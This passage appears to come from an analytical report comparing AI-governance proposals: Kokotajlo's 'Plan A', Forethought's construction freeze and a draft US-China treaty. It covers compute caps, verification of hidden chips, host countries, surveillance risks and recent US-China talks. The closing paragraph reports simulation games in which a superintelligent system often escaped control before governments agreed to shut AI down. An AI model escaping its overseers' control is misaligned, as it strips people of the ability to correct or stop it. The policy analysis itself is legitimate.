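Forethought leans towards the opposite design, at least to begin with. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, countries would need several years to build these facilities before they could race with more compute, which would provide some protection.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a "very reasonable alternative" but that he preferred Plan A for several reasons. He argued that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar models. A safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, and a country would have that much only if it had kept building. More chips would also let more people benefit from AI.

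Better algorithms are also easier to steal than chips, so a secret project would gain more from progress in software. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale or on particular chips.

Its main argument for stopping construction first is the one economists make about irreversible choices. Governments will learn more about whether they can verify an agreement and reliably destroy data centres. If they restrict construction first, they can still build later, although it will take time, whereas if they build first and the safeguards fail, they must destroy very valuable property. The argument is persuasive about hardware, but software progress is irreversible too, so neither design keeps every option open. The better choice depends on whether extra chips or new algorithms would be more dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

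In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who had worked on the scenario also favoured heavy limits on the supply of compute over trying to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter thought such limits alone could often gain 15 to 30 years, but gave no calculation.

### Deciding what to allow

According to *total research transparency would be nice*, countries under Plan A would settle on rules mainly through published research, which would let everyone see what a company was doing and object. In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban.

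*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out half of what an agreement should contain. Treaties normally replace such contests of power with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Governments may refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy unless they know how they would settle disagreements without destruction. Dangerous experiments are also much harder to recognise than missile launches, and experts will often disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

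One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system. The author thought open research and mutual vulnerability would be safer than the present race even without a better system. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection that countries might refuse to sign.

The draft treaty has clearer rules about who decides. The council can act only if all its members agree, and each member can veto changes proposed by the technical body. The body's director can change limits immediately for security reasons, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

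The proposal is much less clear about when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, including several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and protection against misuse. They set no test for whether a condition has been met. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely, and the other could end it only by leaving the treaty. This veto makes a hasty restart less likely but may give a country that wants to restart a reason to withdraw.

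### Host countries

Mongolia and Canada appear in Plan A mainly as places to put other countries' data centres. The podcast's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that if she were Canadian, she might protest against a foreign power's huge building programme, which another country might one day need to destroy. Kokotajlo replied that governments could choose any willing country. He expects several to volunteer, because a host could demand money, information about the research or part ownership of the data centres.

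A host with such power could seize or destroy the chips itself, so both superpowers would have to trust it. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over which countries should have that power, but he thinks they could succeed.

The arrangement becomes harder once Europe or another power catches up. Forethought points out that Europe would presumably have to put some of its data centres within China's reach and some within America's. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European intelligence explosion, and China and Europe could cooperate against the United States.

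### Undeclared chips

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in large data centres and the others through sales records. If China had 8% of the world's compute and hid 1.5% of its own chips, a secret project would have about 0.12% of the world's total. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

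This decade is one reason Plan A does not pause AI indefinitely. If declared projects keep advancing, they can stay ahead of hidden ones, but a hidden project can copy everything the declared projects publish. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict publication instead, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

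More generally, Kokotajlo argues to 80,000 Hours that if a secret project with a tiny share of the chips could build superintelligence in two years, today's largest laboratories could do it in months, so the world would be in even greater danger without an agreement. This is a good reason to want a deal, but not evidence that it would hold, because the secret project would carry on while the large laboratories held back.

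The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s requires a much more detailed search. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing the cluster limit would therefore depend heavily on sales records and informants.

Chip smuggling makes both agreements harder to reach. If China's government doesn't know where smuggled chips are, it cannot prove to the United States that it has no secret project, even if it has none. Kokotajlo therefore favours either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

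### State power

Under Plan A, governments would gain physical access to most of the world's AI computing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this would make it easy to spy on almost anything people did with AI, including running a business or planning an election campaign. The plan's guarantee that companies delete users' conversations would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute. Up to 100 million more would have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those limits, only about 0.1% of the compute would have any guarantee. The plan would also ban more advanced open models, which people could otherwise run privately.

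One co-author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much more private computing. Another participant doubted that governments would choose the version that protected privacy, since they could agree among themselves on one that did not.

Kokotajlo argues that Plan A spreads power better than an unrestricted race. If several companies and countries have similar AI, none can easily dominate the others, and publishing training methods makes it harder for a company or president to give AI a secret political agenda. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for their treaty, warning that without it one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. The treaty would also define inspectors' powers narrowly and have more than one country control them.

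These replies address control of frontier AI better than they address surveillance. Publishing how a company trains its models does not stop a government from reading its citizens' conversations, and joint control by the United States and China offers little protection if both governments want access to those conversations.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, according to Axios. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. Neither arrangement limits data centres, chip factories or training, and as far as the public announcements show, the two governments did not discuss such limits.

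The talks could still help prepare for such a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with steps to build confidence and share information. They acknowledge that neither government had the political will for the full treaty when they wrote the proposal.

Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and expect their country's position to improve over time. They might want a deal if they came to fear AI itself or decided that they could not catch up. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses less confidence that they will decide they cannot catch up, because China already leads in electricity production, batteries and industrial robots. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead has more reason to continue.

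Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 simulation games in which participants play governments and AI companies. Players for the United States and China fairly often agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped control. He now thinks Plan A should have started with American regulation, such as a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers. The United States could then ask China to match it.
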